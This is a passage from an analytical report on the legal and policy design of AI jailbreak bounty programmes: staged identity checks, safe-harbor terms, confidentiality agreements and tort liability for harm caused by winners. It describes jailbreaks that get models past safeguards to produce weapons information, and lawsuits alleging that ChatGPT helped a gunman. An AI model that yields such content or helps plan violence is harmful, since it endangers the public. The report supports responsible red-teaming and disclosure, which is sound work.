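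EU member states must offer their residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and the EU's rules require it to support both selective disclosure and pseudonyms. That would help European participants, but most of the 30 countries in the example programme may have nothing similar. Even with credentials, participants need to give a name at payout, because tax forms and sanctions screening both require one. An issuer could do the screening and certify the result, but OFAC does not appear to have said it would accept this. If a weapons answer leaks and a participant's name is stored only on their own phone, nobody can contact them unless the issuer keeps a way to identify them.

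Platforms can also rely on reputation. In early 2026 the Node.js project, which maintains widely used software for running JavaScript, began accepting HackerOne reports only from people with a Signal score of at least 1.0. The score reflects the quality of a person's past reports. Since February, newcomers without a score have had to contact the team through a chat service, according to *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

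A long track record takes a lot of work to build and is easy to lose, so people who have one have a reason to follow the rules. A sponsor can rely on the record without knowing the person's legal name if the account can't be transferred, but a ban on transfers is hard to enforce without that name. HackerOne forbids transfers and won't let anyone change the name on an account's tax form. However, reputation mostly reflects skill, and a patient attacker could earn it through legitimate work. Requiring a record also excludes newcomers, whom open contests are meant to attract. A sponsor could let newcomers build a record on harmless tasks before they apply for hazardous ones.

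Donating the money to charity often doesn't avoid the problem of paying an unknown person. HackerOne requires a tax form even from researchers who donate the whole bounty. US tax law will usually treat them as having earned the money because they choose where it goes. The IRS has an exception for some awards that the payer passes to charity, but only if the winner did nothing to be chosen, which rules out someone who entered a contest and submitted a jailbreak. Huntr offers to donate a prize when Stripe can't pay into the winner's country. That solves the banking problem but may not solve tax or sanctions problems.

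A sponsor has a better argument for skipping identity checks if it promises participants no money. It could announce that it will give $5,000 to a charity of its own choice for each accepted finding, so that no participant has a claim to the payment. This should remove most of the tax paperwork, but the sponsor would still be commissioning work, which is a problem if the participant lives in an embargoed territory. It would also attract fewer people who need the income, and it would not discourage anyone who entered to get the dangerous answer.

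### Staged checks for the example programme

The sponsor could ask all 400 registrants for a username, an email address and a country, and check the country against their IP addresses to exclude people in embargoed territories. That would be enough for the task with planted customer records. The 120 people who want the weapons questions would first go through an identity check, and the verification company would tell the platform only that each is an adult, is not on a sanctions list and has no second account. Someone without an acceptable document could still report a jailbreak through an unpaid channel, as long as they left out any hazardous answer.

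The 12 winners would then supply a tax form and a payment account in the same name. The platform would screen the winners against the sanctions lists again, because those lists may have changed since the contest opened. The platform would publish these steps on the registration page. The verification company would delete the documents of people who dropped out or failed as soon as the appeal period ended.

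## Writing safe-harbor and platform terms for people whose intent is unknown

A sponsor that stages its identity checks will never learn the names of most of the 400 registrants in the example programme, but it still has to decide what to promise them. A safe harbor is a promise not to punish conduct that meets stated conditions. Participants want one because much of what a bounty pays for would otherwise break a developer's rules and might break the law.

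### What a participant risks without permission

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of most popular AI systems prohibited jailbreaks and other attempts to get past safeguards. Someone who enters a contest normally has the sponsor's permission, but only for the models and dates in the contest rules. That permission doesn't cover trying the same prompt on a competitor's model or continuing after the closing date, and someone who finds a jailbreak without entering a contest doesn't have it at all.

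The most likely penalty is losing an account. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied existing works. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and the company may also block the researcher's credit card and email address. Many researchers need the same account for other work, so the threat of suspension alone can deter them from testing.

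A company could also sue for breach of contract, since users accept its terms when they open an account. It would probably recover little, because a jailbreak that someone reports privately rarely causes a measurable loss. It could more easily send a threatening letter and close the account. In 2020 Facebook sent such a letter to two New York University researchers whose browser plug-in collected advertisements from users who had agreed to share them. When the researchers refused to disable it, Facebook suspended their accounts, which also cut them off from its official research tools, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which represents them.

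The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) also allows companies to sue, and prosecutors to charge, anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access by entering files or accounts that are off-limits to them, but not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. This favours people who write jailbreaks, because they type into a chat window that the company has opened to them. But the Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off-limits or whether only technical barriers can.

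A developer could argue that a classifier is a technical barrier and that a jailbreak breaks through it. The argument seems weak when the model only writes new text, and much stronger when the jailbreak exposes another customer's files. In 2024 OpenAI, defending itself against a copyright lawsuit, accused The New York Times of using prompts to hack ChatGPT and produce evidence.

### How far the Justice Department's policy goes

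Since May 2022, federal prosecutors have had instructions not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. *9-48.000*, the CFAA section of the Department of Justice's manual, defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the findings primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer. The policy was still in the manual in May 2026.

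Parts of the policy help pseudonymous participants. Prosecutors must not bring a case merely because someone broke the terms of a web service open to the public. The department's examples include using a pseudonym on a social network that bans them. Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

A participant has less protection after a warning. If a company expressly withdraws its permission, for instance in a cease-and-desist letter that the person receives and understands, the department treats any later access as unauthorised. A clearly worded ban might have the same effect, so someone who returns under a new username after a ban takes a greater risk than someone who was never warned.

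The policy may not cover the weapons task, because it concerns security flaws, and a model can explain a toxin without giving anyone access to a system. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne has asked the department for guidance on AI.

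The policy also doesn't bind state or foreign prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and a defendant can't enforce it in court. Federal prosecutors should drop a case only if the available evidence shows that the person intended good-faith research, so someone who has left no record of their purpose may find it hard to benefit. When the Department of Justice announced the policy, it warned that calling something research is "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith, such as those who look for flaws to extort money.

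### The copyright decision of October 2024

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, including software. A company can sue over a violation. A wilful violation for private financial gain can also be a crime, which may worry a participant who hopes to win $5,000.

Every three years the Copyright Office considers exemptions from the ban. Security researchers obtained one in 2015. In the 2024 round, HackerOne, academics and others asked for a similar exemption for people who test AI systems for bias, harmful outputs and other failures. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, supported an exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, recommended against it.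 The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted all the Register's recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register concluded that companies' control over their own online services, not section 1201, held the research back. She reasoned that companies can close an account whatever copyright law allows, and cited Longpre and colleagues, who had written that legal protection alone does not prevent suspensions.

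She also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything. Most district courts have held that logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the user lacks permission, though hacking the login system would be different. It was also unclear whether people who get past a chatbot's safeguards ever reach a copyrighted work, since other software may stand between them and the model.

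The refusal therefore brought researchers some comfort. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* and Cohen's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* both interpret it as confirming that neither jailbreak prompts nor opening a new account after a ban violates section 1201. That reading is reasonable but a little too confident. The Register was judging the evidence before her, which she called thin on some points, and courts don't have to agree with her. Opening a new account after a ban could still be unauthorised access under the CFAA.

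The decision will stand for some time, because exemptions from the next round would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office took petitions for that round until 24 August 2026 and published its proposed rules on 28 October.

### Protecting conduct instead of credentials

Since the law leaves these gaps, researchers have asked companies and legislators for explicit protection. The main AI proposal grew out of research on social media. In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to exempt public-interest research from its terms. Facebook considered the idea for months, then refused, saying it could not tell good-faith use of the research tools from bad-faith use.

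In 2022 Alex Abdo and four co-authors published a draft law through the institute. It would protect any project that meets certain conditions, without first judging the people who run it. "Anyone can rely on the safe harbor", they wrote, as long as they comply. They didn't limit it to researchers and journalists because people without formal credentials do much of the useful work, "researcher" and "journalist" are hard to define, and a company or government with the power to define them could exclude its critics. If a company sued, the researcher would have to show a court that the project had met the conditions.

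A bounty would fail those conditions. The project's purpose must be to inform the public, and the researcher may not give the information to a government body. A confidential weapons finding that a sponsor shares with a government AI institute would violate both conditions. Abdo and his co-authors wrote about social media posts and advertisements, which are safe to publish, so their proposal needs substantial changes before it can apply to dangerous model outputs.

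In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers for two voluntary promises. Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would not sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim and waive any conflicting terms of service. Under the technical safe harbor, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account, offer an appeal, and restore wrongly suspended accounts.

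In return, researchers would have to test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across someone's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. Afterwards, the company would not be the only judge of whether they had met these duties. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, which Longpre and colleagues thought left room to punish unwelcome findings. OpenAI widened its safe harbor to cover some model safety research after seeing an early draft.

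Later proposals still focused on conduct. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also led by Longpre, called for standard flaw reports, shared rules for researchers, and legally protected disclosure programmes that accept a much wider range of flaws. It also called for a way to send one report to every affected developer, since a single flaw may affect many models.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for safe harbors that cover auditors and independent researchers. Testers would have to follow published rules of engagement, disclose findings responsibly, and avoid misusing sensitive information or breaking other laws. The safe harbors would protect them from lawsuits and account suspensions but would not give anyone blanket immunity. Anyone who claimed protection would have to show, afterwards if necessary, that they had met the conditions.

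Brundage and colleagues also warn against a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the tester is held responsible for harm. This danger is greater when participants are anonymous, because someone harmed by a leaked weapons answer may never find the participant who leaked it, whereas a professional auditor has an address and perhaps insurance. A sponsor should therefore waive only its own claims against participants, not anyone else's.

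### HackerOne's safe harbor, clause by clause

On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt for their own programmes. According to HackerOne's guidance, its older safe harbor for software research is on by default in new programmes, but customers have to select the AI version. After that, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off. Participants can check the programme's page for a badge showing that it has adopted the AI version.

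HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* opens by declaring good-faith AI research "authorized activity". This may be its most valuable clause, because access the owner has authorised does not normally violate the CFAA.

The next clause limits that protection to research that targets systems the company owns or controls and that the participant reports while the programme is active. Read literally, it doesn't protect participants who attack a model but find nothing to report, which describes most people in an open contest. It also might not protect someone who finds a jailbreak on the last day and reports it a day late. HackerOne probably intended neither result, but a sponsor should correct the wording before using it for a contest.

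The company then makes three promises. It will exempt good-faith research from any conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". It will not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical safeguards. If someone else takes legal action, the company will make known that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the company has the information.

None of these promises mentions accounts. A participant who is exempt from the terms has a good argument against a suspension, but no right to an appeal or to a restored account. The text therefore provides most of the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but little of the technical safe harbor.

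The definition of good faith is close to the Justice Department's but broader in two ways. It covers any "unintended outcome" as well as security flaws, so it should cover a model answering a weapons question. It also leaves out the word "solely", so a researcher may presumably have another motive, such as winning a prize. The activity must still avoid harm to the public, and the researcher must use the findings primarily to make the system or its users safer.

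HackerOne says that conduct may not count as good faith if it involves withholding findings unless someone pays, causing unnecessary damage, extracting sensitive data or copying a system to build a competitor. Extracting sensitive data is the aim of the personal-data task in the example programme, so if the sponsor pays only for planted records, it should state that taking those records counts as good faith. HackerOne also tells researchers to ask before doing anything doubtful and makes clear that its statement does not bind third parties.

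HackerOne advises its customers not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively without clear evidence of bad faith. Both protections appear only in its customer guidance, not in the statement itself, so a participant might struggle to enforce them. A sponsor that accepts both can copy them into its terms.

### Whether someone unnamed can claim the protection

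HackerOne's statement doesn't require a legal name. It protects "you", which could easily mean whoever holds the account. The same is true of the legal safe harbor from Longpre and colleagues.

Good faith is partly a state of mind, but much of the evidence for it is in the logs of the company running the model. Suppose one pseudonymous participant gets an answer to a listed weapons question, stops, and reports the jailbreak within an hour. Another gets the same answer, uses the jailbreak on 200 further questions about production and storage, and reports it a week later. A reviewer who knows neither name can see from the logs that there is support for the first participant's claim to good faith and strong evidence against the second's.

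The logs don't show whether the first participant also copied the answer into a private file or sold the jailbreak, and knowing the participant's name wouldn't settle this either. From the logs alone, a reviewer can conclude that someone followed the rules on the sponsor's system, but not that they acted in good faith.

A safe harbor can protect an unnamed participant from the sponsor, but the participant will probably have to give up their anonymity to use it against anyone else. If another company sues the person behind a username, or the police search their home, they have to prove that the account was theirs, and court proceedings will usually expose their name.

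The sponsor can make it easier for participants to prove their good faith. When a report arrives, the platform could issue a digitally signed receipt with the time, the questions and the message identifiers, but not the dangerous answer. The participant could also sign the report with a cryptographic key that only they hold, and later prove that they wrote it by signing something else with the same key. They could then delete the dangerous answer without losing the evidence.

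Asking for money should not count against a participant who claims an advertised bounty. HackerOne objects to people who withhold a finding until someone pays, and the Justice Department's example of bad faith is extortion. A person who writes, "Pay me $20,000 or I will publish this", clearly fails both tests. It is harder to judge someone who finds a jailbreak on their own, tells the developer that it exists and asks what it is worth before sending the details. This person has made no threat but is still withholding the finding for money.

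Some programmes, such as 0DIN, recommend that participants submit an abstract before the full report. On a programme with HackerOne's wording, a participant who did this could seem to be withholding a finding. Terms should therefore allow people to ask about the price, and define bad faith as a threat to publish, sell or use the jailbreak. Developers may object that this would also let finders bargain over the price, but a published price list would largely solve that problem.

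The proposals differ on who decides whether someone acted in good faith. Abdo and his co-authors' draft law would leave the decision to a court. Longpre and colleagues would have an independent reviewer hear account appeals, ideally within a fixed time such as 30 days. HackerOne tells companies and researchers to try to agree, and to look to best practices if they can't, but doesn't say who decides if they still disagree. That may work between a company and a professional researcher with a reputation to protect. An anonymous participant has less bargaining power and is less likely to go to court, so they have a greater need for a designated reviewer.

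### What a private promise cannot do

A sponsor can waive only its own legal claims. If a participant's code damages another company's computer, that company can still sue. HackerOne states that its customers cannot authorise research on other companies' AI systems, so a contest that covers several models needs permission from each developer. A platform that pays for flaws in models it doesn't own can't waive the developers' terms.

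A sponsor cannot bind prosecutors, but its permission can still help, because the Justice Department won't charge anyone with unauthorised access if the system's owner had authorised it. This applies only to offences defined by a lack of permission. A sponsor's permission is no defence to the offences involving weapons information, child abuse images or, in Britain, documents useful to terrorists.

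HackerOne's promise not to report a researcher also needs an exception for apparent child abuse images, which US providers must report even if a participant triggered them accidentally and in good faith. A sponsor should remain free to contact the police if a participant seems to be planning violence. It can state both exceptions openly and promise to describe the testing accurately in any report it makes.

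A safe harbor also depends on the sponsor's willingness to honor it. HackerOne calls a safe harbor a binding commitment, and a US court could enforce one that participants had relied on. But an anonymous participant may be unable to afford a lawyer or unwilling to tell one who they are. Terms that forbid the sponsor to sue help more than terms that only give the participant a defence, because the participant may never have to go to court.

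### The case for knowing who is testing

Companies that prefer to choose their testers have a serious argument, because judging conduct afterwards may come too late to prevent harm. If a participant obtains a useful weapons answer and passes it on, withdrawing their protection a month later does not undo the disclosure. OpenAI selects members of its red-team network through an application and commissions work from them, for some as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. Because it selects its testers, it can at least contact them.

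Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor would not enable any more misuse than there already is. Anyone who broke the rules would lose its protection, so the law would deter malicious people as much as before. This is largely right about legal protection, because someone who wants to make a nerve agent is unlikely to worry about a breach-of-contract claim.

The reply is less convincing about account protection. Suspending an account stops a person from asking more questions, whatever their motives, so a promise not to suspend is valuable to a malicious user. The law also deters only people who can be found, so a truly anonymous participant has little to fear from losing the safe harbor.

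Longpre and colleagues partly accept this, because their plan for protecting accounts depends on identity. Developers would let universities, government bodies or non-profits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would use its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse connected with them. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for independent research on Meta's user data. In a more detailed sketch, researchers would register their name, affiliation, topic and timeline beforehand. If the developer's systems flagged an unregistered account, the developer could suspend it.

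Pre-approval by other institutions prevents a developer from choosing only testers it likes, which was one of Longpre and colleagues' main complaints about existing access programmes. But they acknowledge that a developer could still work with only a few partner institutions or leave out critical ones. Pre-approval also doesn't help people who belong to no institution, such as the Melbourne lawyer who topped the original Arena. A non-profit could solve that by approving individuals based on their past reports and keeping their names from the developer.

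A sponsor loses little by promising everyone, named or not, that it will not sue over good-faith testing. But it has good reason to ask who someone is before promising to leave their account open while they extract answers about weapons. For harmless tasks, such as finding planted customer codes, it can offer both protections to everyone.

### Confidentiality agreements and finders with nowhere to report

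Safe harbors protect people only if a programme will accept their findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that independent finders of weapons jailbreaks often have no such programme. They can either apply to a bounty and sign a confidentiality agreement, or go without a safe way to report. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

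In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that its model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google directs users to the feedback buttons in its products, where they can flag a bad answer but can't describe the method behind it. Google has said that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it doesn't consider a disclosure programme the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They also suspect that some developers avoid acknowledging reports for fear that the records would help people sue them.

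People who sign a confidentiality agreement may have to keep their findings secret indefinitely. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. It is unclear whether someone who signs may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw, so a participant who follows the sponsor's terms could leave other companies' users exposed.

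Developers can answer that secrecy protects the public from jailbreaks that still work. That justifies keeping full prompts and dangerous answers secret, possibly for years, but not preventing a participant from saying that a universal jailbreak existed and that the company took four months to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want exceptions for reports to governments and to other affected developers, and those exceptions seem easy to grant.

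A strict confidentiality agreement may achieve little with an anonymous participant, because the sponsor can't easily sue them. People who respect the agreement will stay silent, but those who intend to ignore it lose only the prize. A short agreement with a clear end date is easier to accept, and participants have more reason to keep it.

In 2026 Anthropic launched a more open programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone may submit without a confidentiality agreement. Finders can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the programme and want an equivalent for weapons jailbreaks. They note that Anthropic created it after the US government intervened over the model's cyber capabilities, and they attribute the difference between the two programmes to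 outside pressure, not to the severity of the risks.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* and found that only three allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, the AI Incident Database, and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The researchers also built a free tool that lets people send one report to several developers and coordinators, anonymously if they choose.

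Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a longer-term solution: an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected developer and pay finders from a common fund. It would check submitters' identities, which would deter some of the people who most need a safe channel unless it also accepted unpaid reports under a username.

### Terms for the example programme

The sponsor of the example programme can separate protection from payment. Participants can earn protection through their conduct under a username alone, but must give a name to collect the $5,000 for a finding. Someone who refuses the identity check then loses the money but does not become liable to a lawsuit.

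The terms also have to account for people who break them by accident. A participant who leaves an answer in their browser history for two days has broken a deletion rule, but a sponsor that withdrew all protection over this would discourage others from admitting mistakes. Participants should therefore keep their protection if they promptly report a small breach, but lose it if they sell or share a dangerous answer. The sponsor should have a lawyer adapt the wording below to each country where it accepts participants.

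| Term | Model wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The sponsor authorises participants to test the listed model on the listed tasks until the closing date, including attempts that fail. Weapons questions are open only to people who have passed the identity check. Participants may not seek sexual images of children, test other companies' systems or run code outside the test machine. | Covers people who find nothing to report, and keeps the permission within what the sponsor can lawfully give |
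| Stop rule | Participants stop work on a question once the platform confirms a passing answer. If a real person's details or an apparent child abuse image appears, they stop at once and send the message identifier without a copy. | Gives a reviewer conduct to judge without knowing a name |
| Custody and deletion | Participants submit message identifiers, do not share dangerous answers, and delete any copies within 24 hours of receiving a signed receipt. The platform keeps the original until the appeal period ends, then deletes whatever neither the repair nor the law requires it to keep. | Lets participants prove what they reported without keeping it |
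| Disclosure date | Participants may describe a finding in general terms after a fix or 90 days after reporting it, whichever comes first. Full prompts and dangerous answers stay confidential, but participants may report the jailbreak privately to governments and other affected developers at any time. | Keeps usable attacks private without hiding that the flaw existed |
| Unpaid pseudonymous reports | Anyone who reports a jailbreak in good faith under a username, without a dangerous answer, has the sponsor's promise not to sue. The sponsor will not try to identify them unless the law requires it or there is evidence of planned serious harm. | Gives people a safe channel if they can't or won't show a document |
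| Extra conditions for payment | Winners pass the identity and sanctions checks, supply a tax form and confirm that they have deleted their copies. Asking about the price is not bad faith, but threatening to publish, sell or use a jailbreak is. | Makes a failed check cost the prize, not the protection |
| Appeal | Within 30 days, a participant may ask a named expert outside the sponsor to review a grade, a suspension or a finding of bad faith. They may appeal under their username. The sponsor withdraws protection retroactively only on clear evidence of bad faith. | Prevents the sponsor from being the only judge of its own critics |

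## Who is liable when a paid participant causes harm

The sponsor's terms bind only the people who accept them, so they can't stop an outsider from suing. Suppose one of the 12 winners in the example programme collects $5,000 for a jailbreak that made the model explain how to produce a toxic gas. The sponsor knows the winner only by username, but the platform has the winner's legal name from the tax form. The winner keeps a copy of the answer and months later uses it in an attack, sells it to someone who does, or posts it online, where a stranger finds and uses it. The attack injures a bystander, who wants compensation.

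No court appears to have ruled on a bounty of this kind. Lawyers would have to argue from general tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as carelessness, and from lawsuits over ordinary chatbot use. Most of those lawsuits are at an early stage.

### Claims against the winner

If the winner carried out the attack, the bystander has a straightforward claim for battery, whether or not prosecutors bring charges. A winner who sold the answer is also liable if they knew what the buyer planned, and may be liable for negligence if they had good reason to suspect it. A winner who only posted the answer online is harder to sue in the United States, where the First Amendment protects much publication of dangerous information.

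A bystander with a good claim against the winner may still recover little money. The winner may be in prison, abroad or unable to pay, and personal insurance rarely covers deliberate harm. The bystander's lawyers will therefore look for a company to sue.

### Whether the sponsor was negligent

To win a negligence claim, the bystander must show that the sponsor owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused the injury. In most US states, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care, but they have no general duty to protect others from a stranger's crimes. The bystander would argue that the sponsor created the risk by asking for the answer, while the sponsor would argue that it only failed to foresee a stranger's crime.

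*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) supports the bystander's claim. A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another driver off the road, and that driver died. California's Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest had encouraged the dangerous driving. The example differs, however, because the winner acted deliberately, months after the contest closed, whereas the teenagers were careless and still competing.

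Lawsuits against OpenAI are testing how far a developer's duty extends when it did not pay the person who caused harm. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University in 2025 alleges that ChatGPT advised the gunman (Martin 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Families are also suing OpenAI over a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker killed eight people. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, but she opened another. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to tell the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

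If the Tumbler Ridge claims succeed, they will matter most to a sponsor that received a warning and ignored it. But a bounty makes such warnings harder to recognise. In ordinary use, repeated questions about toxic gas are a reason to review an account, but in a weapons contest everyone asks them. Moderators have to look for other signs, such as questions about a particular building, or a participant who keeps extracting detail after the grader has accepted an answer.

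The sponsor's next defence would be that the attack broke the chain of causation. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as a superseding cause, which relieves the earlier, careless party of liability, but generally not when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on responsibility for AI systems, accepts that a user's malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, but argues that a developer may still share liability for building a tool that was so easy to exploit. A bounty sponsor is in a weaker position than that developer, because its own announcement will have called the outputs dangerous and it will struggle to argue that their misuse was unforeseeable.

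*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that a developer who argues that a jailbreaking user broke the chain of causation would have to prove who the user was. This probably overstates the developer's burden in a US negligence case, where the victim has to prove causation and an unidentified criminal can still be a superseding cause. Anonymity could still hurt the sponsor in practice, because the sponsor may be unable to show that the attacker got the answer somewhere else.

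The bystander may struggle most to show that the bounty made any difference, because the sponsor can argue that the attacker would have found the same answer elsewhere. That argument will be harder to make if the model was unreleased or a grader had confirmed the answer.

### What the prize adds

It is much easier to argue that the sponsor created the risk than to argue the same of a company that only runs a model. The sponsor advertised for people to extract weapons information, wrote the question and paid for the answer, whereas the company can say that the attacker came to it uninvited. The attacker may also have been drawn in by the sponsor's prize or used it to buy materials.

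The sponsor also learns from a winning report that the safeguard fails and how. If it leaves the flaw open for four months and a different user exploits it, the report becomes evidence that the sponsor knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the threat of such lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He concludes that liability after the event is not enough, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to examine models beforehand. A sponsor that avoids bounties for this reason also takes a risk, since a jury may think badly of a company that chose not to look for flaws.

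### Precautions that count as reasonable care

American courts sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the chance of harm, and L is the size of the harm. At a hypothetical $3 each, identity checks on the 120 people who want the weapons questions would cost $360. If one serious misuse would cause $50 million of harm, the checks are worth paying for if they lower its chance by at least about 1 in 139,000 ($360 ÷ $50 million). This estimate leaves out staff time and the loss of honest researchers who refuse to show a passport, but a sponsor would still struggle to justify skipping the checks because of cost.

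Precautions that keep dangerous material away from strangers are the most likely to persuade a court. They include choosing questions whose answers are not hazardous, hiding answers from participants, confining malware to a test machine, and checking identity before giving access to the weapons questions. Reviewing logs during the contest and acting on warnings would also help. The sponsor should keep a dated record of its reasons for each choice, because a jury may judge them years later.

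Sanctions screening and tax forms would help much less, because they are meant to control payments. Following other sponsors' practices is useful evidence of reasonable care, but it does not prove it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that could have warned of a storm, even though most other tugs had none. Gray Swan's practice of keeping guardrails on in its public contests is therefore a sensible minimum for a sponsor, but adopting it would not guarantee protection from liability.

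### Civil aiding and abetting

The bystander could also claim that the sponsor aided and abetted the attack. This requires proof of a more blameworthy state of mind than negligence does, and the US Supreme Court has recently made aiding and abetting harder to prove in several kinds of federal case.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued social media companies whose platforms the group had used. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court held that liability required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the specific wrong. Failing to remove the group's accounts did not meet that standard, and neither did recommending its posts with the same algorithms used for everyone else's.

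*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) took the same approach. Mexico accused seven gun manufacturers and a distributor of knowingly supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* explains that Mexico lost because it had not identified any specific criminal sales that the companies assisted. The Court also said that aiding and abetting usually requires doing something wrong rather than failing to prevent it.

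In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies sued an internet provider over its subscribers' piracy. The Supreme Court ruled in March 2026 that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it (Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026)). Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. After the Court's June decision in *Cisco v. Doe*, plaintiffs can no longer use two human-rights statutes to sue companies for helping foreign governments commit abuses, according to Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*.

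The bounty's sponsor was more active than any of the services in *Taamneh* or *Cox*. It chose the task, offered money for it and tailored the contest to producing dangerous text. The bystander can argue that this is the active conduct the Court found missing. But the sponsor induced people to break a model's safeguards, not to attack a station. Unless the sponsor knew what the winner intended, it did not consciously take part in the attack, and the claim would probably fail.

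That could change if the sponsor learned of the plan before it paid. Suppose a moderator reports that the winner has been describing an attack, and the sponsor sends the $5,000 anyway. The sponsor would then have paid a particular person while knowing about a particular crime, which is much closer to the participation the Court requires.

These rulings don't control every claim. The statute in *Taamneh* applies only to international terrorism involving a group designated by the US government. If the winner acted alone, the bystander would rely on state law, and state courts may define aiding and abetting more broadly. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), which Congress cited as a model for the terrorism statute, a federal appeals court held a burglar's partner liable for a murder he committed during a burglary. She had kept the accounts and helped sell the stolen goods, and the court considered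 violence a foreseeable result of the burglaries. Unlike her, a sponsor isn't helping with any crime when it runs a test.

### Whether the participant works for the sponsor

An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. A principal can be similarly liable for an agent's wrongs. Under US law, a person becomes an agent by agreeing to act on someone else's behalf and under their control.

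Contest participants probably don't meet that test. They choose when to work and how to attack the model, and they can leave at any time. Some rules do control how they work. Gray Swan, for instance, requires them to write every attack by hand, without scripts or bots. But it excludes its own employees and current contractors from winning prizes, which suggests that it regards entrants as neither.

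Payment makes the winner look more like a contractor, especially if the sponsor sets detailed tasks and owns the results. Companies are usually not liable for harm caused by independent contractors unless they chose the contractor carelessly or the work is inherently dangerous. An open contest doesn't choose its participants, and a court could treat that as either no selection or a very careless one. Even if the winner were an employee, releasing gas in a station months later would fall outside the scope of employment.

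Vetting participants can both increase and reduce a sponsor's liability. A sponsor that invites 20 experts, trains them and supervises their work looks more like an employer or principal than one that opens a website to 400 strangers. But it has also taken much more care, which will usually matter more.

### Claims against the platform

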